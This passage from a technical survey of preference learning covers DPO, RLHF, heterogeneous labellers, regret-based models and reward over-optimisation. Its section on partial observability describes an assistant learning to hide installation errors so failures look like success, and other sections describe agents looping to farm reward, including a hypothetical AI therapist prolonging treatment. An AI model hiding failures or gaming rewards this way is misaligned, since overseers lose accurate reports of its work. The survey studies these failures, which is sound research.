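*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) examines how well direct methods can serve a population with several types of people. The goal is a single policy that maximises the average reward across types, minus the usual KL penalty.

DPO doesn't reach this goal, because its implicit rewards follow the Borda count too. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which DPO favours a mediocre response. One type of person gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, another gives them 4, 1 and 0, and a third gives them 0, 1 and 0. DPO ranks medium summaries first, although their average reward is 1 and that of short and long summaries is 1.33. The effect is small here, since medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons, and a KL penalty would keep such a narrow lead from changing the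 policy much.

DPO's ranking also depends on which responses developers compare, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top answer for 136. The comparisons were simulated from real people's answers to the surveys.

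Without information about who made each comparison, no method can learn how responses rank by average reward across people. This extends the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues to people whose choices are noisy. Direct methods can improve, however, if developers record a little information about who made each comparison.

One option is to link two comparisons by the same person. In the student example with kappa at 10, someone asked twice to choose between S and P would give the same answer 69% of the time. If everyone had identical preferences and chose S 58% of the time, the two answers would match only 51% of the time. The extra agreement is a measure of how much people differ. Shirali and colleagues use linked comparisons to estimate this variation and correct the DPO loss for it. The correction is approximate, but in a small synthetic test it moved the policy towards the responses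 with the highest average reward.

A fuller option is to have one person of every type judge each pair, and train only on the pairs where they all agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their individual odds multiply, so the chance that everyone picks A divided by the chance that everyone picks B is the exponential of the sum of their reward differences. The total reward, and hence the average, can therefore be learned from the pairs where everyone agrees.

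Suppose a panel has four students from the majority and one from the minority, and kappa is 10. After multiplying by kappa, each majority student favours S by 1 and the minority student favours P by 10. The sum favours P by 6, so unanimous panels choose P about 400 times as often as S. P is the right answer by average utility, but only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous.

Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of people, a loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree if it is to lead to the best policy with unlimited data.

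Learning rewards separately from the policy avoids the problem. Developers can fit one reward model to the comparisons from each type of labeller, average the rewards, and train the policy on the result, using all the data. The split between reward learning and policy training therefore preserves information that direct training has to discard. However, training and storing several reward models takes more compute and memory, and developers must know each labeller's type.

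Shirali and colleagues tested the agreement method on Llama 3 8B with three types of simulated labeller, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Compared with training on pooled labels, the method raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a separate reward model. The researchers kept sampling the labellers' choices until they agreed, so the test doesn't account for the data that would be lost by discarding disagreements.

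### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, the model returns a mean and a variance, and training maximises the chance that a score drawn for the winner exceeds one drawn for the loser:

P(A beats B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

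Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has a shape similar to the logistic curve. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. A wide range of scores for a response suggests that hidden context matters for it. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this range may not shrink with more data.

The method was tested on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was more harmless. Pooling the labels hides which question each labeller was answering. In the mean-and-variance model, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with the two pooled. This drop shows that the method detected the conflict without any information about the two sets of instructions.

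The researchers then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. They counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about helpfulness on ordinary prompts:

| Reward model | Labels | Harmful answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
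| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution helped only when responses were judged by a cautious score, the distribution's 1st percentile. A response then scored badly if either group of labellers would probably object to it. This suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but in other settings it could let a small minority veto useful answers. The experiment tested only the reward models, not policies trained on them.

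The formula treats the scores of two responses as independent, although one person's opinions of both are usually related. Given Chidambaram and colleagues' result, the learned range is better read as a sign that people disagree than as a measure of how tastes vary across the population.

### Changing the fit or serving groups separately

Aouad and colleagues keep the single reward but replace the logistic loss with one that depends only on whether the reward ranks the two responses as the labeller did. The best-fitting reward then agrees with the majority on each pair where possible, and people with strong preferences no longer count for less than others. They prove that this method ranks responses correctly by average utility if people's tastes vary symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with AI personas based on real people, disagreement with the population's true ranking fell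 from 12% to 8%.

The symmetry assumption fails in the student example, where a small group differs from the average far more than everyone else does. With kappa at 10, the method would still rank S first, because S wins most comparisons.

Chidambaram and colleagues instead try to discover types of people and train a policy for each. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several policies and uses each labeller's choices to estimate how likely they are to belong to each type. It then retrains each policy with the DPO loss, giving more weight to labellers who probably belong to its type, and repeats both steps. Another algorithm combines the policies into one, limiting how much worse off any type is than under the policy trained for it.

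The method was tested on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. For the opposites, accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% when people chose between two options, and 58.4% for both when they chose among three. These results agree with the theory, but models trained with known types reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

In another test, which simulated labellers from opinion polls in four countries, EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The combined policy did better by its own standard, cutting the largest loss for any group from 3.18 to 1.73. So far, the evidence that discovering types of labeller automatically works is weaker than the evidence that pooling them causes harm.

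Developers who know something about their users can give different answers to different groups. In the student example, giving each group its preferred response would yield an average utility of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the best single answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every named group at once, even when groups overlap. Its algorithm needs only one comparison per person, but it requires each person's group memberships during both training and use.

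They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a prompt, and some users may not want a chatbot to record or infer their group.

### Whether average utility is the right aim

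The case against pooling depends on what a policy should achieve. Someone who believes in majority rule could say a reward model that ranks S first has lost nothing, because 80% of students prefer S. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Roughly, if individuals and society both choose rationally under uncertainty, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the student example, P is better only if a unit of utility for the minority counts for more than 40% of a unit for the majority, and comparisons between responses can't establish how the two groups' units relate.

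Shirali and colleagues give a more practical argument. Comparisons never determine the zero point of anyone's rewards, so a sensible way of combining rewards shouldn't depend on it. Suppose developers choose the response with the highest minimum utility across groups. They choose P, because its lowest utility is 0.5 and S's is 0. Adding 1 to both of the minority's utilities changes none of the minority's choices, but it raises S's lowest utility to 0.6, so the developers now choose S. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem. Neither does the rule used by Chidambaram and colleagues, because it compares each group's reward with what that group could have had, so the zero points cancel.

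In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Micha (2025) proposes judging methods by basic conditions of fair voting instead of by average utility. One condition, Pareto optimality, requires the reward to rank A above B if everyone does. Micha reports that a Bradley-Terry fit can violate even this condition when the reward must be a linear function of the responses' features. She describes another rule that satisfies it and also agrees with the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so.

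Developers may also want a rule that gives people no reason to lie. Under the Borda count, a labeller can help their favourite response by pretending to dislike its closest rival. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers rules that remove this incentive, and its main example lets one randomly chosen person decide. For the students, this rule would answer S 80% of the time and P 20%, giving an average utility of 0.50, which is a sixth less than always answering P would provide.

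Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population. Shirali and colleagues also prefer the average, but say that how to combine people's rewards is a social and policy question, and that policymakers might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged people.

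## What a comparison reveals about what a person values

Pooling loses information because people differ, but a learner can also misread the comparisons of one person with settled values. Someone who prefers one course of action to another may be judging what happened, how well the system acted or what they expect to happen next. They may also have missed something important. Some misreadings happen when developers fit a reward, so a direct method could avoid them. In other cases the comparisons themselves are misleading, which harms both RLHF and direct methods.

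### Summed reward or regret

When Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots, they assumed that people tend to prefer the clip with more total reward:

P(A beats B) = logistic(total reward in A − total reward in B)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how well the system acted. Their measure is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point. If actions have predictable results, the formulas are:

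regret(clip) = best possible total from the start − (reward during the clip + best possible total from the end)

P(A beats B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A))

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal, and starts five steps away. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. The robot loses 2 points in each clip, so the summed-reward account predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The best possible total from the start is −5. After clip A the robot needs three more steps, for a total of −5 and a regret of 0. After clip B it needs seven more, for a total of −9 and a regret of 4. The regret account therefore predicts that people will choose A 98% of the time.

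The accounts also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high summed reward, but it is still a bad decision. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues measure regret by an action's expected result rather than its actual one.

They tested both accounts on a game in which people guided a delivery van around a grid, after learning what each outcome was worth in dollars. Fifty people gave 1,812 preferences between clips. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them well. The average logistic loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so the regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%.

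Rewards learned with the regret formula also produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward formula when there were few comparisons. With many comparisons, both formulas did well. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons only to help the summed-reward formula. Without them, it produced a policy worse than random driving.

What a comparison reveals also depends partly on how developers ask for it, because people can learn to judge in either way. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some participants each clip's total reward and others its regret. Participants' choices moved towards whichever measure they saw, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people one of the two rules also worked within the same game. In a new game, people taught to use total reward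 still did so, but the teaching had no significant effect on those taught to use regret, perhaps because the harder rule had tired them.

For a single chatbot reply, the two accounts usually agree. If two replies answer the same prompt and the exchange then ends, both regrets include the best possible reward for that prompt, so it cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. The dispute matters for conversations with several turns and for systems that take many actions.

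### When an advantage is mistaken for a reward

The advantage of a single step is its regret with the sign reversed. It is zero for the best available step and negative for any other. If people judge by regret but developers fit the summed-reward formula, the network learns an advantage, which the developers then use as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out when this does harm.

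In the robot example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, although the true reward for both is −1. Using the exact advantages as rewards is harmless, because the highest possible total is 0 and the robot gets it only by going straight to the goal. Training can also be faster, since the reward for each step now depends on whether the robot moved closer to the goal.

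However, comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point. The network could fit them equally well by scoring a step towards the goal at 1.5 and a step away at −0.5. A robot that steps back and forth would then earn 1 point per round trip forever, while reaching the goal would end the game, so training on these scores would produce a robot that never reaches it. Adding a constant to every reward did no harm when the policy gave one response per prompt, but it matters here because the robot controls how long the task lasts.

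Knox and colleagues compared this use of the scores with taking the highest-scoring action at each step. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether a loop earned a positive total and whether the best policy finished the task. Adding clips that continue after the task ends, with no further reward, brought the zero point closer to where it should be.

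The comparisons in this example contain the right information, but it is lost in the second stage of training, policy optimisation. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids this loss because moving the zero point doesn't change which action scores highest.

Language-model developers already do something similar when they score a single reply and ignore later turns. In a conversation, this is hard to justify if people judge by summed reward, but it makes more sense if they judge by regret, because the score then already includes the reply's effect on what can follow. Adding up these scores over a whole conversation could still cause the problem with loops.

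### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the regret account to train a policy without a reward model. They assume that the best policy maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, weighted by a number alpha. For such a policy,

advantage of an action = alpha × log(policy's probability of that action)

They then put this expression into the regret formula:

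loss = −log logistic(alpha × (log probability of winner's actions − log probability of loser's actions))

Each log probability is a sum over the steps of the clip. If alpha is 1 and the policy steps towards the goal 90% of the time and away 10% of the time, the formula predicts that people prefer clip A to clip B at odds of 81 to 1. Because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, the zero point is no longer arbitrary.

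DPO is a special case in which each clip is a single action from the same starting point, so the normalising term cancels. When clips are longer and end in different situations, the summed-reward account leaves a term for the value of each ending, which must be estimated. Regret already includes that value, so the regret account doesn't leave this extra term.

In simulated robot-arm tasks with one comparison per pair of clips, contrastive preference learning outperformed earlier methods in five of six tasks when the policies received exact positions. When the policies received camera images, contrastive preference learning did about as well as a method that learned a reward first, while training 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters. However, the comparisons came from a simulated judge that followed the regret account.

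With real human comparisons, contrastive preference learning beat the same two-stage method on three of four simulated walking and hopping datasets but did much worse on the fourth, scoring 48.3 against 71.6. Hejna and colleagues had only 100 or 500 human choices per dataset, so they first trained a model to predict people's choices and used it to label more clips. Although the method had no reward model in this test, it still relied on a learned model of people's choices.

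Unlike a policy or an advantage, a true reward can still apply when the environment changes. If a road closes, the turns a delivery van has learned may be useless, but a reward for reaching the destination still allows it to find another route.

### Treating means as ends

People often choose something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. We can't tell from her choice alone which is true. This ambiguity affects direct methods too, because a policy trained directly on her choice would also learn to serve vegetables.

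RLHF can add a second problem by rewarding the means every time they occur. Marklund and colleagues study a system that moves between three situations, which we can think of as waiting, doing a chore and receiving a payoff. Suppose their true rewards are 0, −1 and 20. Each attempt to move from waiting to the chore has a 1 in 15 chance of succeeding. From the chore, the system can stay or move on to the payoff, which leads back to waiting. The best policy always moves on, earning 19 points every 17 steps on average, or 1.12 per step.

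Suppose the learned reward gives the chore 2 points instead of −1, because people were pleased to see the system get that far. Moving on scores 22 points every 17 steps, or 1.29 per step, while staying at the chore scores 2 per step. The trained policy therefore stays at the chore forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends has this effect if the payoff is large and rare enough. They also show how standard reward learning can produce complete confusion. Suppose people compare single steps by their immediate reward plus the reward they expect afterwards, and the reward model scores only the situation each step leads to. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the total value that people expect from each situation, apart from a constant.

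This is consistent with the finding that an exact advantage makes a harmless reward. An advantage measures a step against the alternatives, so lingering can't earn more than making progress. If the reward is instead a value, which measures the situation itself, the system collects it again for every moment it stays there.

Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, because it earns a reward each time and curing the patient would end the treatment. They accept that a responsible developer would notice and fix this, but expect other cases to follow.

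The split causes the looping, because the people in these examples chose correctly but the reward model was fitted to a wrong interpretation of their choices. A method that treats the choices as evidence about which action to take gives the policy no reward to collect repeatedly. The loop also can't arise within a single chatbot reply that the reward model scores once.

### Separating goals from beliefs

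The regret account assumes that people know the best course of action, which is often false. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third account in which people add the rewards in a clip to their own estimate of what will follow:

score(clip) = total reward during the clip + believed value of where it ends

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a treasure five steps to its right and loses 1 point for each step. In clip A, it moves one step left, to the edge of the grid. In clip B, it moves two steps right. Someone who knows the grid ends there expects six more steps after A and three after B, so they would give A 3 points and B 5. Someone who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right might expect only two more steps after A. They would then give A 7 points and prefer it to B.

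A learner that uses the regret account and knows the true layout would wrongly infer that the person sees something valuable on the left. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by learning two functions, one for rewards and one for the person's expectations. The data can separate the two functions because clips that end in the same place have the same expected future, so any preference between those clips must come from what happened within them.

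They prove that a reward learned in this way expresses the person's true goals even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The proof assumes that some reward function can express those goals and that the person imagines the future in the same way after every clip. It also requires preferences over all possible clips, which developers never have.

The separate reward is useful here. The comparisons reflect the person's mistaken belief, so a policy trained directly on them would learn to go left. A learner that separates the person's goal from this belief can combine the goal with a better map.

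### What labellers believe about the system's abilities

People may also misjudge how well the system will act. A road along a cliff may be the best route for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a poor driver. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the best possible policy in the regret formula with the policy the labeller imagines the system will follow.

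They tested whether such beliefs affect comparisons by first showing some people a video of a simulated self-driving car. One group saw the car drive safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving.

After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen safe driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect may differ for ordinary judgements.

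Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations in which an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent made no random moves, it scored 7.92 if the simulated labeller knew this, but 3.47 if the labeller thought half its moves were random. When half its moves really were random, it scored −7.36 with a labeller who knew this and −8.45 with one who expected none. Accurate beliefs weren't always best, though, because with 10% random moves the agent scored highest with a labeller who expected none.

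These agents learned through contrastive preference learning, so the results show that labellers' beliefs can harm a policy even when there is no reward model. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about the system's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour during training.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Even someone with accurate beliefs about a system's abilities can't judge what they don't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an assistant that installs software while a person sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a package, the person can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never attempted it.

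To see what RLHF would learn, suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. Installation succeeds half the time. When the log shows nothing, the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so an empty log seems worth −1.2 points on average.

| Policy | How good it looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
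| Install and hide errors | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Don't install | −1.2 | 0 |

The reward model learns how good each outcome looks to the person, so the trained policy hides errors. If the person came to believe that more than five in six silent logs hid a failure, showing errors would look better than hiding them.

Lang and colleagues call the first kind of failure deceptive inflation, where the policy makes people overestimate it more to look better. In the other kind, overjustification, the policy makes people underestimate it less but does worse work as a result. For example, an assistant might print a long log that the user doesn't want, because the user would otherwise doubt that it had done anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if what people see depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures.

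Here the people making the comparisons lack information, whereas with hidden context the reward model lacks it. The loss therefore comes before the split between reward learning and policy optimisation. Lang and colleagues say their analysis also applies to DPO, because its implicit reward would fit the same misleading judgements.

Knowing exactly what evaluators believe can help RLHF find the best policy. Lang and colleagues tested four simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF failed to do so. A version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account succeeded in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. But some information can still be missing however many comparisons developers collect. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used a command to hide errors, comparing logs can't reveal whether the person would mind the assistant using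 it. To find out, developers would have to show evaluators more than the log or let them question the system.

### Whether preferences are values

The accounts so far assume that a person has a reward function and that the difficulty is inferring it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption and argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, using concepts such as kindness and fairness. The resulting preference doesn't record the values behind it.

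They also argue that people may have no fixed way of trading some values against others. Suppose someone can't decide between a frank answer and a gentle one. If the two were exactly equal, correcting a small error in the frank answer should make it the better choice. If the person still can't decide, giving each answer a single score can't represent their attitude. Forcing the person to choose produces a comparison but hides that they had no settled preference.

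Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a labeller's comparison may not express a personal preference. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises their view that labellers judge how well an output meets certain standards in a particular context. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, followed instructions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A labeller could judge a polite refusal to be the better response for a chatbot to give while personally wanting the answer.

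If this is right, the information is lost before the split, and training a policy directly can't recover it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include DPO among the methods they criticise. They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on.

The best reply is that RLHF doesn't need preferences to be values. A reward model can predict which response meets a standard without being a theory of what people ultimately care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own account of what labellers do supports this reading. A chatbot also has to give some answer even when frankness and kindness conflict, so its developers have to make a trade-off, and comparisons at least let people influence it.

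This reply works best for narrow tasks with an agreed standard, where Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward learning. It is weaker for a general assistant, because a standard that suits a medical question may not suit a request for comfort, and the comparisons don't record which standard the labeller applied. Developers could ask labellers for their reasons as well as their choices, and use those reasons with or without a separate reward model.

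## How policy optimisation magnifies errors in the reward

Even when developers interpret comparisons correctly, the reward model they fit will contain mistakes. The first stage of RLHF minimises average error over a sample of pairs, and a large mistake about a rare response adds little to that average. The second stage shifts the policy towards whatever scores highest, which can make that rare response common. The result is over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

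### A rare mistake with a large effect

Suppose the reference policy gives response X 99% of the time and response Y 1% of the time. X has a true reward of 1 and Y a true reward of 0. The reward model scores X correctly but gives Y a score of 5.

If developers test the reward model on pairs drawn from the reference policy, only 2% of the pairs will contain both responses. On those pairs the reward model predicts that 98% of people will choose Y, when 73% choose X. Yet its accuracy over all pairs is less than one percentage point below a perfect reward model's.

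Under the formula for the best policy, the odds of answering Y rather than X are

(0.01 / 0.99) × exp(4 / beta)

| Policy | Chance of Y | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Beta at 2 | 7% | 1.28 | 0.93 |
| Beta at 1 | 36% | 2.42 | 0.64 |
| Beta at 0.5 | 97% | 4.87 | 0.03 |

If Y were instead excellent and the reward model scored it far too low, the mistake would do much less harm, because the policy would only lose a response it rarely gave anyway.

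A low enough test error guarantees a good policy, and the same formula shows how low it must be. If the highest and lowest learned rewards for a prompt differ by R, training can't multiply any response's probability by more than exp(R / beta). The average error over the trained policy's responses is therefore at most exp(R / beta) times the average error over the reference policy's. Here R is 4, so the factor is 55 when beta is 1 and 2,981 when beta is 0.5. For that guarantee, the test error may have to be thousands of times lower than the error developers would accept in the final responses.

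This guarantee covers only tests on the reference policy's own responses. A dataset built from other models' responses might never include Y. Zhu and colleagues proved a related result in 2023 (cited in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*). They showed that a policy trained on the ordinary maximum-likelihood reward can fail even though the reward estimates converge, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the right responses.

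Some errors are harmless, such as a constant added to every score (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). Random noise needn't make the true reward fall either. If the true reward and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the true reward still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of learned reward. The error on Y is dangerous because it is large and positive, and the policy can learn to give Y more often.

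### Over-optimisation curves

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised against the smaller models with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

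With both methods, the true reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

PPO: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how quickly errors in the reward reduce that improvement as d grows. For best-of-n, quality peaks when d is a / (2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

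The average true reward shows the same rise and fall when a better response, W, is added to the example. Suppose W has a true and learned reward of 2, and the reference policy gives X 69.9% of the time, W 30% and Y 0.1%. The average true reward is 1.30 under the reference policy, 1.41 with beta at 2, 1.48 with beta at 1 and 0.87 with beta at 0.5. The average learned reward rises throughout, from 1.30 to 3.40. The true reward rises at first because W is already common, whereas Y has to become hundreds of times more likely before it lowers the average much.

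Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

The best-of-n results also show that over-optimisation doesn't require reinforcement learning. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a large enough sample has the same effect, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates.

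### Direct methods over-optimise too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also over-optimises, even though it trains no separate reward model, so the separate model can't be the whole problem. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a direct method whose loss stops falling once the preferred summary leads by a fixed margin. They tried seven values of beta for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

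As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. Many runs with a weak KL penalty performed best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy and over-optimised less, as its finite target would suggest. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for PPO also fitted these results, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the true reward. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward was almost unrelated to the win rate.

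Part of the explanation is that, as critics found, the IPO and DPO losses control only the ratio between the probabilities of compared responses. Suppose response A won one comparison against response B and lost another. With a uniform reference policy, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, even if the policy almost always answers C, which nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that infinitely many such policies can minimise the loss when every prompt has some unseen response and the comparisons leave its probability undetermined, as conflicting judgements can.

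The theorem proves that bad solutions exist but doesn't prove that training finds them. However, in a toy problem with a single recorded preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto responses absent from the data.

The comparisons don't determine the score that a separate reward model gives C either. RLHF is better protected than offline DPO, because its KL penalty lowers the policy's objective if it starts answering C. This protection fails if the reward model overrates C by enough to outweigh the penalty.

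### Evidence from current models

Newer kinds of reward have not removed the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. A stronger AI judge, not used in training, graded the models' answers to separate test questions.

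For the largest model, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% after 240 training steps and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The stronger judge could be mistaken too, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the training judge's score rose. The experiment didn't fit a reward to human comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model can't have caused this divergence.

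A judge that compares responses without scoring them can also mislead a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to choose the better of two stories, then used them to train story-writing policies with online DPO. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the other judges' training data and rated the final policies.

Judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately, but in seven of eight matched settings they produced policies with a lower peak rating. One policy trained by a reasoning judge reached an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

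The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so these results don't establish that reasoning makes a judge worse for training policies. The large judge that rated the policies answered without reasoning first, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different AI judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it favoured the policies trained by non-reasoning judges in only 42 pairs. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason not to choose a judge solely by its accuracy on a fixed test set.

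A policy can also learn slowly from a highly accurate reward model. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy improves slowly if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy usually produces, even if it ranks them all correctly. Their lower bound on training time grows tenfold when the variance of the scores falls to a thousandth of its original value. Since this variance depends on which responses the policy gives, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

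### A stronger KL penalty

The simplest remedy is to raise beta. In the example with X and Y, raising it from 0.5 to 2 cuts the chance of Y from 97% to 7%. But the penalty also holds back real improvements, because it depends on how far the policy moves, not on whether the move is good.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward that PPO could reach at a given distance from the initial policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues tested five values of beta, the weight on the penalty, from 0.002 to 0.1. The policy trained with the smallest value did best, with a peak rating above 1,100, compared with less than 400 for the largest. A penalty can therefore make a policy worse than the errors it prevents would.

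The right distance depends partly on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad and colleagues study a simplified setting in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward. They prove that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence from the reference policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful distance by only about 0.7.

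The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, a curve based on the square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns. They selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy rather than training new policies.

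### Reward-model ensembles

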